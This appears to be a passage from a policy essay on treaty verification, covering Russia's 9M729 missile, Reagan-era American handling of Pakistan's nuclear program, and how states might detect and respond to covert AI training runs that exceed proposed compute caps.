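After the treaty ended, Russia declared a moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles. Western governments replied that it had already deployed some 9M729s. On August 4, 2025, Russia announced that it would no longer limit where it put such weapons. According to a senior Ukrainian official, it began firing the 9M729 at Ukraine on August 21. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) reported that Russia had fired it 23 times by the end of October, as well as twice in 2022.

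A Ukrainian military source said that one of these missiles, fired on October 5, had flown more than 1,200 kilometers, at least two and a half times the maximum that Ryabkov had claimed. Ukraine has an interest in publicizing Russian violations, but there was also physical evidence. Reuters reviewed photographs of debris from an attack the same day that killed four people in the western village of Lapaiivka, more than 600 kilometers from Russian territory. Two fragments were marked 9M729. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control specialist, examined the images with colleagues and found the parts consistent with how he expected the missile to look.

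People without access to secret intelligence could now judge the American charge, more than eleven years after the State Department first published it. By then the INF Treaty had ended, so the evidence could no longer help save it. Russia has since moved on to a newer intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, whose arrival in Belarus is the most recent event in Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*. New START, which Obama's critics accused him of staying silent to protect, expired in February 2026.

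## What did American silence about Pakistan's nuclear program buy, and what did it cost?

In building a bomb, Pakistan broke a series of promises to Washington, and its agents broke American export laws while Congress was making aid depend on nuclear restraint. Pakistan did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it never joined, so the case does not test treaty law. But the American records are unusually full, and they show how a government behaves when it knows of a breach and needs the help of the state responsible.

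Pakistan began its weapons program in 1972 and first tested a bomb in 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq ruled the country from 1977 to 1988. The program's most important site was Kahuta, where the metallurgist A. Q. Khan ran a plant that enriched uranium in centrifuges. A bomb usually needs uranium enriched to about 90%, compared with 5% or less for ordinary power reactors.

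### From punishment to partnership

The United States tried punishment first. The 1976 Symington amendment barred aid to countries outside the treaty that set out to enrich uranium for weapons. In 1979 the Carter administration learned of the Kahuta plant and suspended aid, but Pakistan carried on. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* includes a cable from that June in which the State Department admitted it had "reached a dead end". Officials gave up hope of closing the plant and now wanted only to keep Pakistan from testing a bomb or passing the technology on.

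Gerard Smith, a senior American envoy, told Pakistan's foreign minister that Pakistan was "entering the valley of death" because India could destroy it. The minister answered that the value of a nuclear capability lay in having it, not in using it. Smith then asked European aid donors to join in pressing Pakistan and found little support.

In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The following month the US defense secretary, Harold Brown, told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside for the time being and concentrate on strengthening Pakistan. Deng, whose country already had a special nuclear relationship with Pakistan, advised Brown not to mention the subject to the Pakistanis.

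American help for the Afghan resistance passed through Pakistan. In 1981 the Reagan administration offered Zia a multibillion-dollar aid package and F-16 fighters, and Congress waived the Symington amendment for five years. Officials argued that Pakistan would have less need of a bomb if it had modern weapons and a close friendship with the United States. The State Department's intelligence bureau was doubtful, and had written in March that Pakistan "will not give up this program."

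### Private warnings without a penalty

The United States kept quiet in public but confronted Pakistan in private. In the spring of 1982, American intelligence found Pakistani agents abroad trying to buy metal hemispheres of the kind used in nuclear explosives. In July Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia in secret. Zia denied everything. The next day he told Walters that the American information must be right, but he then called it a "total fabrication" in his written reply to Reagan. Walters could not decide whether Zia didn't know what his own officials were doing or was a "superb and patriotic liar".

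Walters took the double answer as Zia's way of saving face while quietly promising that it would not happen again. A private complaint is meant to allow that kind of retreat. But the purchases continued, and in October Walters went back with drawings of Pakistani bomb designs. Zia gave his "word of honor" that Pakistan would not develop a weapon.

In November Secretary of State George Shultz wrote to Reagan that there was "overwhelming evidence that Zia has been breaking his assurances". He laid out options ranging from cutting off aid to issuing a warning, and clearly preferred the warning. On December 7 Reagan met Zia at the White House and set four limits, listed by the National Security Archive. Pakistan was not to assemble or test a nuclear device, transfer the technology for one, violate international safeguards, or reprocess plutonium outside those safeguards.

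The administration was also deciding whether to fit Pakistan's F-16s with an advanced radar warning receiver. The CIA's deputy director opposed this because Pakistan would probably let China examine the receiver. Other CIA analysts replied that if Washington refused, it would lose its influence over Zia, which would damage its efforts against nuclear proliferation. Pakistan got the receiver. By the analysts' reasoning, the United States could never withhold anything from Zia, since each refusal would reduce the influence it hoped to use later.

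A fifth limit followed in 1984, when officials agreed that Reagan should ask Zia not to enrich uranium above 5%. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) documents their disagreement over what to threaten. The Pentagon wanted to warn of the "gravest impact" on relations, while Kenneth Adelman's arms control agency wanted to say that aid would end. Adelman told Reagan that anything vaguer might lead Zia to expect American aid even while he stockpiled bombs.

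In his letter of September 12, Reagan told Zia that enriching uranium above 5% would have "the same significance" as breaking the earlier limits, but he did not mention ending aid. Zia replied in November, promising to do nothing to embarrass the administration, but he did not mention the 5% limit. The following March, the administration notified Congress that it would sell Pakistan 500 Sidewinder missiles.

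| Limit | What happened | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear test (Congress, 1981) | Pakistan tested in May 1998 | Automatic sanctions in 1998 |
| No buying of bomb parts (Walters, 1982) | Buying continued | None |
| No assembly of a device (Reagan, 1982) | A source reported a finished weapon in 1985; unconfirmed | None |
| No enrichment above 5% (Reagan, 1984) | Above 5% by June 1986, above 90% by August 1987 | None |
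| No illegal purchases in the United States (Congress, 1985) | A jury convicted a Pakistani buyer in December 1987 | Aid cutoff, invoked and waived in January 1988 |
| No possession of a device (Congress, 1985) | Presidents certified compliance through 1989 | Aid cutoff in October 1990 |

A warning loses force each time the other side ignores it without penalty. Suppose Zia at first thought Washington was equally likely to be serious or bluffing, and that a serious Washington would punish any given breach 60% of the time. He would then expect a 30% chance of a penalty for his first breach. After one unpunished breach, he would put the chance that Washington was serious at 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%, and the chance of a penalty next time at 17%. The chance of a penalty would fall to 8% after two unpunished breaches and about 4% after three. By 1987 American officials were still delivering strong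 messages, but Zia had five years of evidence that these were unlikely to lead to a penalty.

### Smugglers, amendments and certificates

In 1984 US customs agents arrested a Pakistani, Nazir Ahmed Vaid, who was trying to smuggle krytrons out through Houston airport. Krytrons are fast switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. Vaid made a plea bargain, and the United States merely deported him. The State Department denied that it had gone easy on him, and its lawyers had drafted a request for vigorous prosecution. But Arch Turrentine of the arms control agency conceded that some in the department "may have been reluctant to push too hard". He thought the outcome had signaled to Pakistan that Washington was fairly relaxed about its weapons program.

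Congress responded in 1985 with two laws. The Solarz amendment cut off aid to any country without nuclear weapons that illegally obtained, or tried to obtain, American goods for making a bomb. The president could waive the cutoff. The Pressler amendment, which applied only to Pakistan, allowed aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did "not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one.

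Senator John Glenn had wanted the president to certify that Pakistan neither had a bomb nor was developing one. The White House and its supporters won weaker wording, which covered only possession. A president who had read the intelligence could hardly have signed Glenn's version. The weaker wording also showed Zia that Pakistan could keep its aid as long as Washington could say that Pakistan had not assembled a bomb.

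Adelman (1986), in *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Programs and US Security Assistance*, told the White House that Zia "has lied to us again". Pakistan was now enriching uranium to levels suitable for one or more bombs. Adelman wanted to give Zia a "stark choice" between enrichment and American aid, and thought he might well choose the aid, but the State Department preferred hints. In its briefing book for a visit by Pakistan's prime minister that July, the department warned that Kahuta, at full capacity, could make enough material for several bombs a year, but also stated that Pakistan did not possess a bomb. Reagan signed the certificate in the autumn.

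A second smuggling case began in July 1987, when customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez. According to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013), he was trying to buy beryllium and a special steel used in centrifuges, and had offered a bribe for an export license. Adelman wanted to cut off aid under the Solarz amendment and restore it only if Pakistan stopped the smuggling and accepted a verifiable halt to enrichment above 5%. The State Department objected that this would weaken Reagan at a critical stage in talks with Moscow over Afghanistan.

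In August Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, told Zia that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90%. Zia laughed this off and said Washington would have to accept his word.

On December 17, 1987, the jury convicted Pervez, and Reagan certified the same day that Pakistan had no bomb. Twelve days later the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that the smuggling network could not exist without the Pakistani government's "approval, protection, and funding". In January Reagan invoked the Solarz amendment and waived it. He certified again later in 1988, against the formal advice of the arms control agency.

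Norman Wulf, the agency's new acting director, warned in December 1987 that the U.S.-Pakistani relationship would probably not outlast the Afghan war unless Pakistan showed nuclear restraint right away. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. President George H. W. Bush certified that October that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, but he refused to do so in October 1990, and most American aid stopped. By some accounts Pakistan had taken its weapons work further that year, so the refusal may have rested partly on new evidence, but Washington also no longer needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army.

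### Why automatic penalties soften findings

In April 1998 President Clinton asked a group of evangelical leaders to stop supporting a bill that would punish religious persecution abroad with automatic sanctions. He did not expect a reporter in the room. Deseret News' *Clinton Assails Automatic Sanctions* quotes him as saying that such laws create pressure "in the bowels of the bureaucracy to fudge the finding".

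The earlier rule for when to accuse shows how this pressure works. An accusation was worthwhile when *p*, the probability that it was correct, exceeded *L* / (*G* + *L*), where *G* was the gain from a correct charge and *L* the loss from a wrong one. Now suppose that any official finding also triggers a penalty that damages the government's own policy by *C*, whether the finding is right or wrong. The gain falls to *G* − *C* and the loss rises to *L* + *C*, so officials should make the finding only when

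*p* > (*L* + *C*) / (*G* + *L*).

With the earlier values of 2 for *G* and 3 for *L*, officials need to be 60% sure if there is no automatic penalty and 80% sure if the penalty is 1. If it is 2, they need to be more than 100% sure, so no evidence would be good enough. Officials in this position can, without lying, ask for one more report, define the offense narrowly or put off the meeting at which they would have to decide.

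The State Department seems to have handled China's M-11 missile exports in much the same way. The M-11 can carry a nuclear warhead about 300 kilometers. American law required sanctions for exporting such missiles or their parts, with heavier sanctions for complete missiles. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2006) cites a former head of the CIA's nonproliferation center, who dated the delivery of 34 complete M-11s to Pakistan to November 1992. In August 1993 the Clinton administration found only that China had sent equipment. It imposed the lighter sanctions, then lifted them in 1994 in return for a promise to stop.

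Other government officials thought the State Department was demanding impossible proof. The Wisconsin Project's *China's Missile Sales to Islamabad Worry Washington* quotes one as saying that the department wanted "an actual photo showing a Chinese rocket marked M-11". A senior official defended the department, saying that nobody had confirmed the transfer of complete missiles. But the law also covered attempts and conspiracies to export missiles, so the government did not strictly need to prove a delivery. Pakistan apparently kept the missiles in crates at an air base, which suited the US government because unpacking them might have provoked India to deploy its own.

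In September 1999 the intelligence agencies stated publicly that Pakistan had M-11 missiles from China. Five days later the State Department said it needed a "high standard of evidence" and had not decided. In November 2000, eight years after the reported delivery, it found that China had sent missile items in the more serious category, and announced at the same time that it would waive the sanctions in exchange for a new Chinese promise. Senator Jesse Helms had reportedly helped force the decision by refusing to let the Senate confirm a State Department nominee until it was made.

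The yellow rain affair showed that a high standard of proof can be right. But the department's doubts would have been more convincing if they had not ended just when the finding became harmless. Reagan had done something similar with Pakistan. He made the finding under the Solarz amendment, which he could waive, but kept certifying Pakistan's compliance under the Pressler amendment, which had no waiver.

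A waiver therefore makes an honest finding easier but can leave the penalty without effect. Representative James Leach said in 1987 that the Solarz amendment put so much pressure on an administration that a waiver was "virtually inevitable". He suggested smaller penalties, such as a partial cut in aid. A smaller penalty lowers *C* in the formula, and if officials are willing to impose it, it may do more than a severe one that they always avoid.

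Clinton wanted flexibility too, although presidents have an obvious interest in asking for it. A month after his remarks, India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons and triggered another set of automatic sanctions. The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Seeks Flexibility in Imposing Sanctions* reports that one of his officials, Stuart Eizenstat, complained that these sanctions had worked against American diplomatic and commercial interests. The threat of losing American aid was also weak by then, because the 1990 cutoff had left Pakistan with little to lose.

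### The analyst who contradicted a general

Richard Barlow tracked Pakistan's purchases for the CIA and helped catch Pervez. On July 22, 1987, he went with General David Einsel, the senior intelligence officer for proliferation, to a secret briefing of a House subcommittee. Einsel told the members that investigators had only two cases of Pakistani nuclear purchases, and Barlow interrupted to correct him. In an interview reported by Dawn, Barlow said he told them there had been "scores" of illegal transactions.

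Barlow later sought compensation for what happened to his career. In *Barlow v. United States*, Judge Bruggink accepted that Einsel's testimony had been materially incorrect, though the government later corrected it in writing. One of Barlow's superiors at the CIA testified that he did not think the error was an accident.

In 1989 Barlow moved to the Pentagon and wrote a paper for Defense Secretary Richard Cheney. He concluded that Pakistan meant to use its American F-16s to deliver nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's desk officer for Pakistan, who worked on the paper with him, worried about jeopardizing a new F-16 sale. As Bruggink recounts in an earlier opinion, Cheney received a rewritten version, and the administration formally proposed the sale to Congress on July 11.

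That August, after Barlow had told his supervisor that the CIA might have misled Congress at another briefing, the Pentagon moved to dismiss him and suspended his security clearances. Bruggink found no injustice in this. He concluded that the CIA's witness at the briefing had been truthful within the limits of secrecy, and that the supervisor, who disliked Barlow, had been considering dismissing him since April.

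GAO's *Inspectors General* (1997), a report from Congress's audit office, found that an official investigation had not fully supported its conclusion that there was no reprisal against Barlow. According to Newsweek Pakistan, internal investigators at the CIA and the State Department found that officials had punished him unfairly. Whatever the reason for his dismissal, Congress received a wrong answer in 1987 on a question that affected aid to Pakistan.

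Barlow's most serious allegation, which he repeated in The Tribune's *Enemy within* (2025), is that State Department officials warned Pakistan before the Pervez arrest. Pervez's partner, a retired Pakistani brigadier, did slip out of the United States at the last minute. A few weeks later, Armacost told Zia that the department had alerted Pakistan's government to an issue that needed urgent attention. That alert may have been a tip about the arrest, or only another request to stop the smuggling.

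### Drawing up the account

The main benefit of silence was Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. In 1985 the CIA expected that if Washington cut off aid over the bomb, Zia would reduce his support for the Afghan resistance and speed up his nuclear work, and might even fall from power. Australian and British diplomats in Pakistan also suggested that the country would seek an accommodation over Afghanistan if the aid ended. These fears were reasonable, but Zia had his own reasons for not wanting the Soviet army settled on his border. When the Symington waiver expired in the autumn of 1987, new commitments of aid lapsed, and Pakistan kept supplying the Afghans. This is weak evidence, because the lapse was short and everyone expected it to end, but it suggests that Washington had slightly more room to press Pakistan than it thought.

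The policy may also have delayed a Pakistani test. The ban on testing was the clearest American limit. Congress had attached a penalty to it, the State Department had confirmed in writing that aid would "in all probability" end, and Pakistan could hardly have hidden an explosion. But the aid can't be the whole explanation, because Pakistan waited almost eight more years after losing most of it, and tested only after India had. China had apparently helped with a proven design, and American experts thought by 1985 that Pakistan could be highly confident in its weapon without a full test.

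American silence probably did not cause the bomb. Pakistan's leaders wanted one because of India, and they kept going after the aid cutoffs of 1979 and 1990. It is less clear whether firmer pressure could have limited enrichment. The cutoffs do not settle this, because Carter had far less aid to withhold than Reagan did, and by 1990 Pakistan had finished or nearly finished a bomb. Nobody made a serious threat between 1982 and 1985, when the aid was large and Kahuta had not yet produced enough material for a weapon. Carnegie and Carson place Pakistan among the programs that Washington concealed because it believed it could not reverse them, but Washington never properly tested that belief in Pakistan's case.

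The policy damaged American credibility more directly. Adelman thought Zia had learned that he could lie "with impunity". Members of Congress who suspected the administration of hiding evidence wrote stricter laws, which gave officials more reason to avoid findings. The United States had also spent years urging other countries to deny Pakistan nuclear equipment, which had slowed the program somewhat. Turrentine feared the Vaid case would make it harder to persuade these countries to prosecute smugglers.

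The greatest damage may have come from Khan, who sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Kan cites reported intelligence that Libya also received a bomb design that China had given Khan in the early 1980s. The danger was foreseeable, since Shultz had warned Reagan in 1982 that Pakistan might pass nuclear technology to "unstable Arab countries", and one of Reagan's four limits forbade such transfers.

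American officials tolerated Khan's network while it was buying for Pakistan, and a tougher policy might have left him with fewer suppliers and less to sell. Newsweek Pakistan's profile of Barlow includes a stronger claim, that Iran would have no nuclear program if Washington had broken up the Pakistani networks. This goes too far, because arrests in the United States would have left Khan's European suppliers in business, and Iran could have looked elsewhere for help. Many of Khan's sales also came in the 1990s, after Washington had cut aid and lost much of its influence.

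Reagan's officials had a serious defense. They believed that cutting off aid would endanger the Afghan war effort without stopping Pakistan from building a bomb. In January 1988 the White House said that a cutoff was "unlikely to achieve the nonproliferation objectives" of the law, and events after 1990 largely supported that view. Officials could also argue that India might attack Kahuta. In 1984 a CIA official had called an Indian strike a "near-term possibility" that would probably lead to full-scale war, and an American announcement that Pakistan was close to a bomb could have increased that danger.

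This defense justifies the public silence better than it justifies the lack of private penalties. Officials usually compared their policy with ending all aid, but colleagues had offered them smaller steps. In November 1987, Adelman proposed delaying the yearly certificate for two months. Richard Kennedy, the ambassador for nonproliferation, had suggested making the sale of early-warning aircraft depend on Pakistan's nuclear conduct. Wulf proposed the same kind of link that December, as an "inducement to cut enrichment". An official who read Wulf's memorandum wrote "NO" beside the proposal.

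## What could a state learn about a covert AI training run, and how soon?

As of December 2026, no treaty limits the training of AI models. Several groups have drafted such a treaty, and the drafts that give numbers cap the total arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that any one training run may use. A covert training run would be one that a state secretly carries out above the cap.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed drafts. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. In the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitors those above 10^22. Further training of an existing model is capped at 10^23 FLOP. Owners may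 not keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites (an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip). The coalition also tracks new chips from the factory onward. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as much computation. Other drafts would allow more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which ban training runs above a numerical limit. One sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27, a thousand times MIRI's figure.

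### What outsiders can observe

A large training run needs chips, a building, electricity and skilled people, and a foreign intelligence service might notice any of them. Most of the signs appear before the run starts.

Chips are the easiest input to count because so few companies make them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced ones. They are also expensive, and 10,000 H100s would cost more than $300 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. For reasons like these, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips in preference to searching for secret data centers.

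Records of chips already sold are less complete. In one count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, analysts traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. An untraced chip might be in a secret government facility, or in the server room of a small company whose purchases nobody has looked up.

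Satellites can find large data centers by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and must shed nearly all of it as heat. It may occupy only about 2,000 square meters, and buildings that small rarely have the cooling towers or large chillers it needs. In a test by Joshua Clymer, an image classifier identified every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that. The study was small and used public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. Below 10 MW, though, data centers look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings.

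Finding a data center is also only a start, since the world has between 335 and 1,325 of them above 10 MW. A treaty that required every party to declare its sites would help, because analysts could compare satellite pictures with the declared list and concentrate on the buildings missing from it.

Electricity records can show a large, steady load, which suggests a data center, although cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern. Finer measurements show more, because training repeats the same cycle of calculations and the power draw rises and falls with it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a monitor can usually pick out this rhythm at a site's electricity meter, even if the operator is trying to hide it. But the monitor needs access to the meter, and other kinds of work with a similar rhythm cause false alarms.

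The number of people who can advance the most capable AI models is small, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Intelligence agencies could watch for unusual hiring or for payments to rent chips. If fifty well-known researchers left their companies for a previously unknown institute, this would suggest a project but would not reveal how large a model they were training or whether they had started.

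Usually only an insider or access to the site's computers can show what the chips are computing. An engineer could describe the size and purpose of a run, much as Vladimir Pasechnik described the Soviet germ weapons program he had worked in. Scher suggests offering whistleblowers money and asylum for their families. Intercepted code or logs might also settle the question. A government can lose any of these sources within a day of revealing them, so the best evidence of a forbidden run would be the hardest to share.

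Researchers broadly agree that a state can learn more about a rival's computing hardware than about what the hardware is computing. A 2025 United Nations brief on verification describes hardware as easier to monitor than data or algorithms. In the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states can use their own intelligence to learn the "broad shape" of a rival's activities, such as its investments in chips and power. They do not think this intelligence can reliably reveal the computations in detail.

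Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about sites that both sides can enter. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and training that works almost as well when divided among several data centers. Even so, they think states could verify rules on data center computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. This would require special monitoring hardware in each data center and a shared facility that both sides trust. Inspectors can't install hardware in a building they don't know about, so intelligence agencies would still have to find hidden sites.

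### How many chips could a state hide?

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) makes a stronger claim for detection, arguing that a large unregistered network would probably be discovered through chip counts, inspections or one of the many technicians needed to maintain it. Neither view has been tested against a real covert project.

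Estimates of chip smuggling give some idea of how well outsiders can count hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls, with a median of 660,000, or about 3% of the world's stock. The top of the range is more than five times the bottom, even though Epoch had indictments and press reports to work from. But the smugglers were hiding the chips from American officials, and many of the chips are presumably in ordinary Chinese data centers, which China would have to declare under a treaty.

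The most detailed forecast comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It describes "Plan A", a course the group recommends rather than predicts. In it, the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to move their AI chips into data centers that both can inspect. The forecasters expect the two governments to locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario.

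The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out the plan competently. The 1.5% that Alexander leaves unlocated is just above the top of that range, so it is a cautious figure.

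One branch of the scenario follows a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or one in 400 of the world's roughly 200 million at the time. About half of the world's total is used for AI research, so the declared projects have roughly 200 times as much computing power as the hidden one. Alexander reports that a state with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

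This decade depends on the assumptions that progress in AI comes mainly from computing power and that governments hold back research on algorithms, since new ideas would spread to the covert project but chips would not. The forecasters think other governments would very likely detect a project of this size, but they admit substantial uncertainty, and members of their team had different intuitions.

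Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They and the group behind Plan A are partly worried about different things. Plan A is meant to stop a cheater from overtaking everyone else, so the share matters. MIRI wants to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, and a cheater with 500,000 chips could exceed its limit very quickly.

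### The arithmetic of a run

The time needed to reach a limit is

time = limit / (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second).

An H100 chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose each averages 40% of that maximum, or about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Ten thousand of them then perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^24 operations in 250,000 seconds, or just under three days.

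| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |
| 500,000 | 83 minutes | 14 hours | 58 days |

The first row shows why MIRI would leave groups of up to 16 chips alone: an owner would need five years to break the limit with so few. The last row shows that the covert project in Plan A could break it in 83 minutes. That is a theoretical minimum, because a state that had hidden half a million chips would probably attempt a much larger run. A run of 10^28 FLOP would take it about 19 months.

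The chance of catching a run in progress depends heavily on where the treaty sets its limit. A site with 100,000 chips would need most of a year to exceed a limit of 10^27 operations, but only hours to exceed a limit of 10^24.

Even long observation may not settle whether a run took place. Suppose satellites show that an undeclared site with 10,000 chips operated for a month. In that time, the site could have trained a model using ten times the computation MIRI's limit allows, or it could have only run existing models for government offices, which uses the same chips and much the same power and cooling.

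Governments have also taken far longer to decide what their evidence meant than a covert training run might last. The Obama administration first complained about Russia's 9M729 missile about 17 months after it developed a compliance concern. In that time, a state with 500,000 hidden chips could complete almost nine consecutive runs of 10^27 FLOP each. Discovering a run after it ended would also be less useful than discovering the radar at Krasnoyarsk, which the Soviet Union could demolish. A trained model is a set of files, and closing the data center would not remove the copies.

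### If models need less computation

All these figures depend on the number of operations being a good guide to what a model can do, and it becomes a less reliable guide over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. On that trend, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^25 in three years. Ten thousand chips would then need three and a half months to train it instead of nearly eight years. A site near the limit of what satellites can reliably find could do training that now requires a much larger site.

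The trend depends on research, much of which leaves almost no trace. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, which Scher considers effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and other research has found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on scale. A covert team might therefore make its discoveries unnoticed but still need a large, visible facility to find out which ones work at scale.

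One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement expected researchers to find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, so watching giant data centers would not be enough. Another replied that around 90% of progress in algorithms depends on scale. If the first reader is right, satellites will not be able to verify a limit on computation for long, however good their coverage.

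There may also be no agreed sign of danger. In a discussion of the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, its author pointed out that radar can detect a nuclear missile launch, as both sides know, whereas the equivalent warning for AI would come from a panel of experts "notorious for disagreeing among themselves". The comment was about AI that suddenly becomes much more powerful, which is harder to recognize than a hidden building. It also applies to covert training, because a government that found a secret data center would still have to ask experts how dangerous the model inside was likely to be.

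### Evidence of preparation

A state that waits for proof of the run itself will probably learn of it too late, at least under a low limit. Buying the chips, building the site and connecting the power take far longer than three days, and outsiders can observe these activities best. The think tank IFP recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power that don't rely on the other side's cooperation. Their most useful warning would be that many chips had gone missing or that an undeclared data center was going up.

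Preparations for a covert training run are ambiguous. An unfinished data center could serve many purposes, as could the tunnel at Fordow before Iran installed centrifuges there, so analysts who raise the alarm early will be wrong more often than those who wait.

The treaty's wording can make up for some of this. MIRI's limit on unmonitored chips would work like the ABM Treaty's rule on where to build large radars, which a state could break long before it switched a radar on. A secret site with 10,000 H100s would break the agreement even if it never trained a model, so the accuser would have to prove only that the site existed. If the treaty limited only training runs, the same site would be legal until about three days into its first run.

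## Which response would suit a suspected covert AI training run?

Suppose a treaty bans AI training runs above a certain size, and one government has secretly broken into the network of a data center in another country. The logs it copied suggest that a forbidden run is under way and will finish in about two weeks. Its analysts are only 60% sure, because lawful work with existing models might leave similar logs. The government will lose its access as soon as the other side discovers the break-in. Several other countries have AI chips and could begin forbidden runs within days if they thought the treaty was failing.

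Diplomats have two weeks to address the suspected training run, because the suspected state can copy the model once it is finished. By contrast, the United States could spend six years demanding that the Soviet Union remove the Krasnoyarsk radar.

### A worked example

The payoffs in this example are invented, and silence counts as zero. Stopping a real run before it finishes is worth 20 to the detecting state, and the network access is worth 3. The state loses 10 if other states resume training. It loses 5 if it makes a wrong accusation in public and 1 if it makes one in private. The private complaint has a deadline of a few days, and the figures cover only what happens up to then.

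| | Public charge | Private complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a real run (60% chance in public, 30% in private) | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| Losing the source (certain in public, 50% in private) | −3.0 | −1.5 |
| Other states resume training (20% in public, 5% in private) | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Accusing an innocent state (40% chance of being wrong) | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| **Total** | **+0.2** | **+1.2** |

The first row is the value of stopping the run, multiplied by the chance that the run is real and the chance that the response works. For a public charge, this is 20 × 0.6 × 0.6.

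The private complaint comes out best, even though the table's figures rest on two assumptions that favor a public charge. These are that other governments would cut off chips, cloud services or spare parts, and that the suspected state would mind this more than being seen to retreat. If Kurizaki is right that leaders give way more easily in private, a private complaint and a public charge might be equally likely to succeed. At 60% each, the private complaint would be worth 4.8, and a public charge could never be worth more.

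Keeping the original assumptions and changing one thing at a time gives these results:

| Change | Public charge | Private complaint | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1.2 | Private complaint |
| Confidence falls to 40% | −3.2 | −0.2 | Silence |
| Confidence rises to 80% | 3.6 | 2.6 | Public charge |
| Run nearly finished, so chances of stopping it halve | −3.4 | −0.6 | Silence |
| Source would survive disclosure | 3.2 | 2.7 | Public charge |
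| Other states could not resume training | 2.2 | 1.7 | Public charge |

Silence is best when confidence that a violation occurred is below about 43%, and a public charge is best when it is above 70%. A durable source or slow rivals also favor publicity, because they reduce losses that come mostly from a public charge. A lack of time favors silence, because even a private complaint puts the source at risk and is then unlikely to stop the run.

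The choice also depends on how dangerous the model would be. Silence is best if stopping it is worth 10 instead of 20, and a public charge is best if stopping it is worth 40. Two governments with the same intelligence could choose differently because their experts disagree about the danger.

### Going public

A public charge can reach the countries and companies that supply the suspected state with chips and equipment, and it also warns everyone else. Exposing a run may be worthwhile even after it ends, because other governments can strengthen their computer security before anyone uses the model against them.

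The accuser might be able to avoid revealing its network access by publishing satellite pictures of the data center, much as the United States showed its U-2 photographs in 1962 without mentioning Penkovsky. But this would work well only if the treaty also banned undeclared data centers, since the pictures would not show what the chips were doing.

The greatest danger of publicity is how fast other states could react. In the nuclear cases that Carnegie and Carson studied, a neighbor that decided to build its own bomb needed years, which gave diplomats time to reassure it. A country that already has enough AI chips could start a forbidden run the same week. Once exposed, the violator might also start training openly because it felt it had nothing left to hide.

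### The charges against DeepSeek and Moonshot

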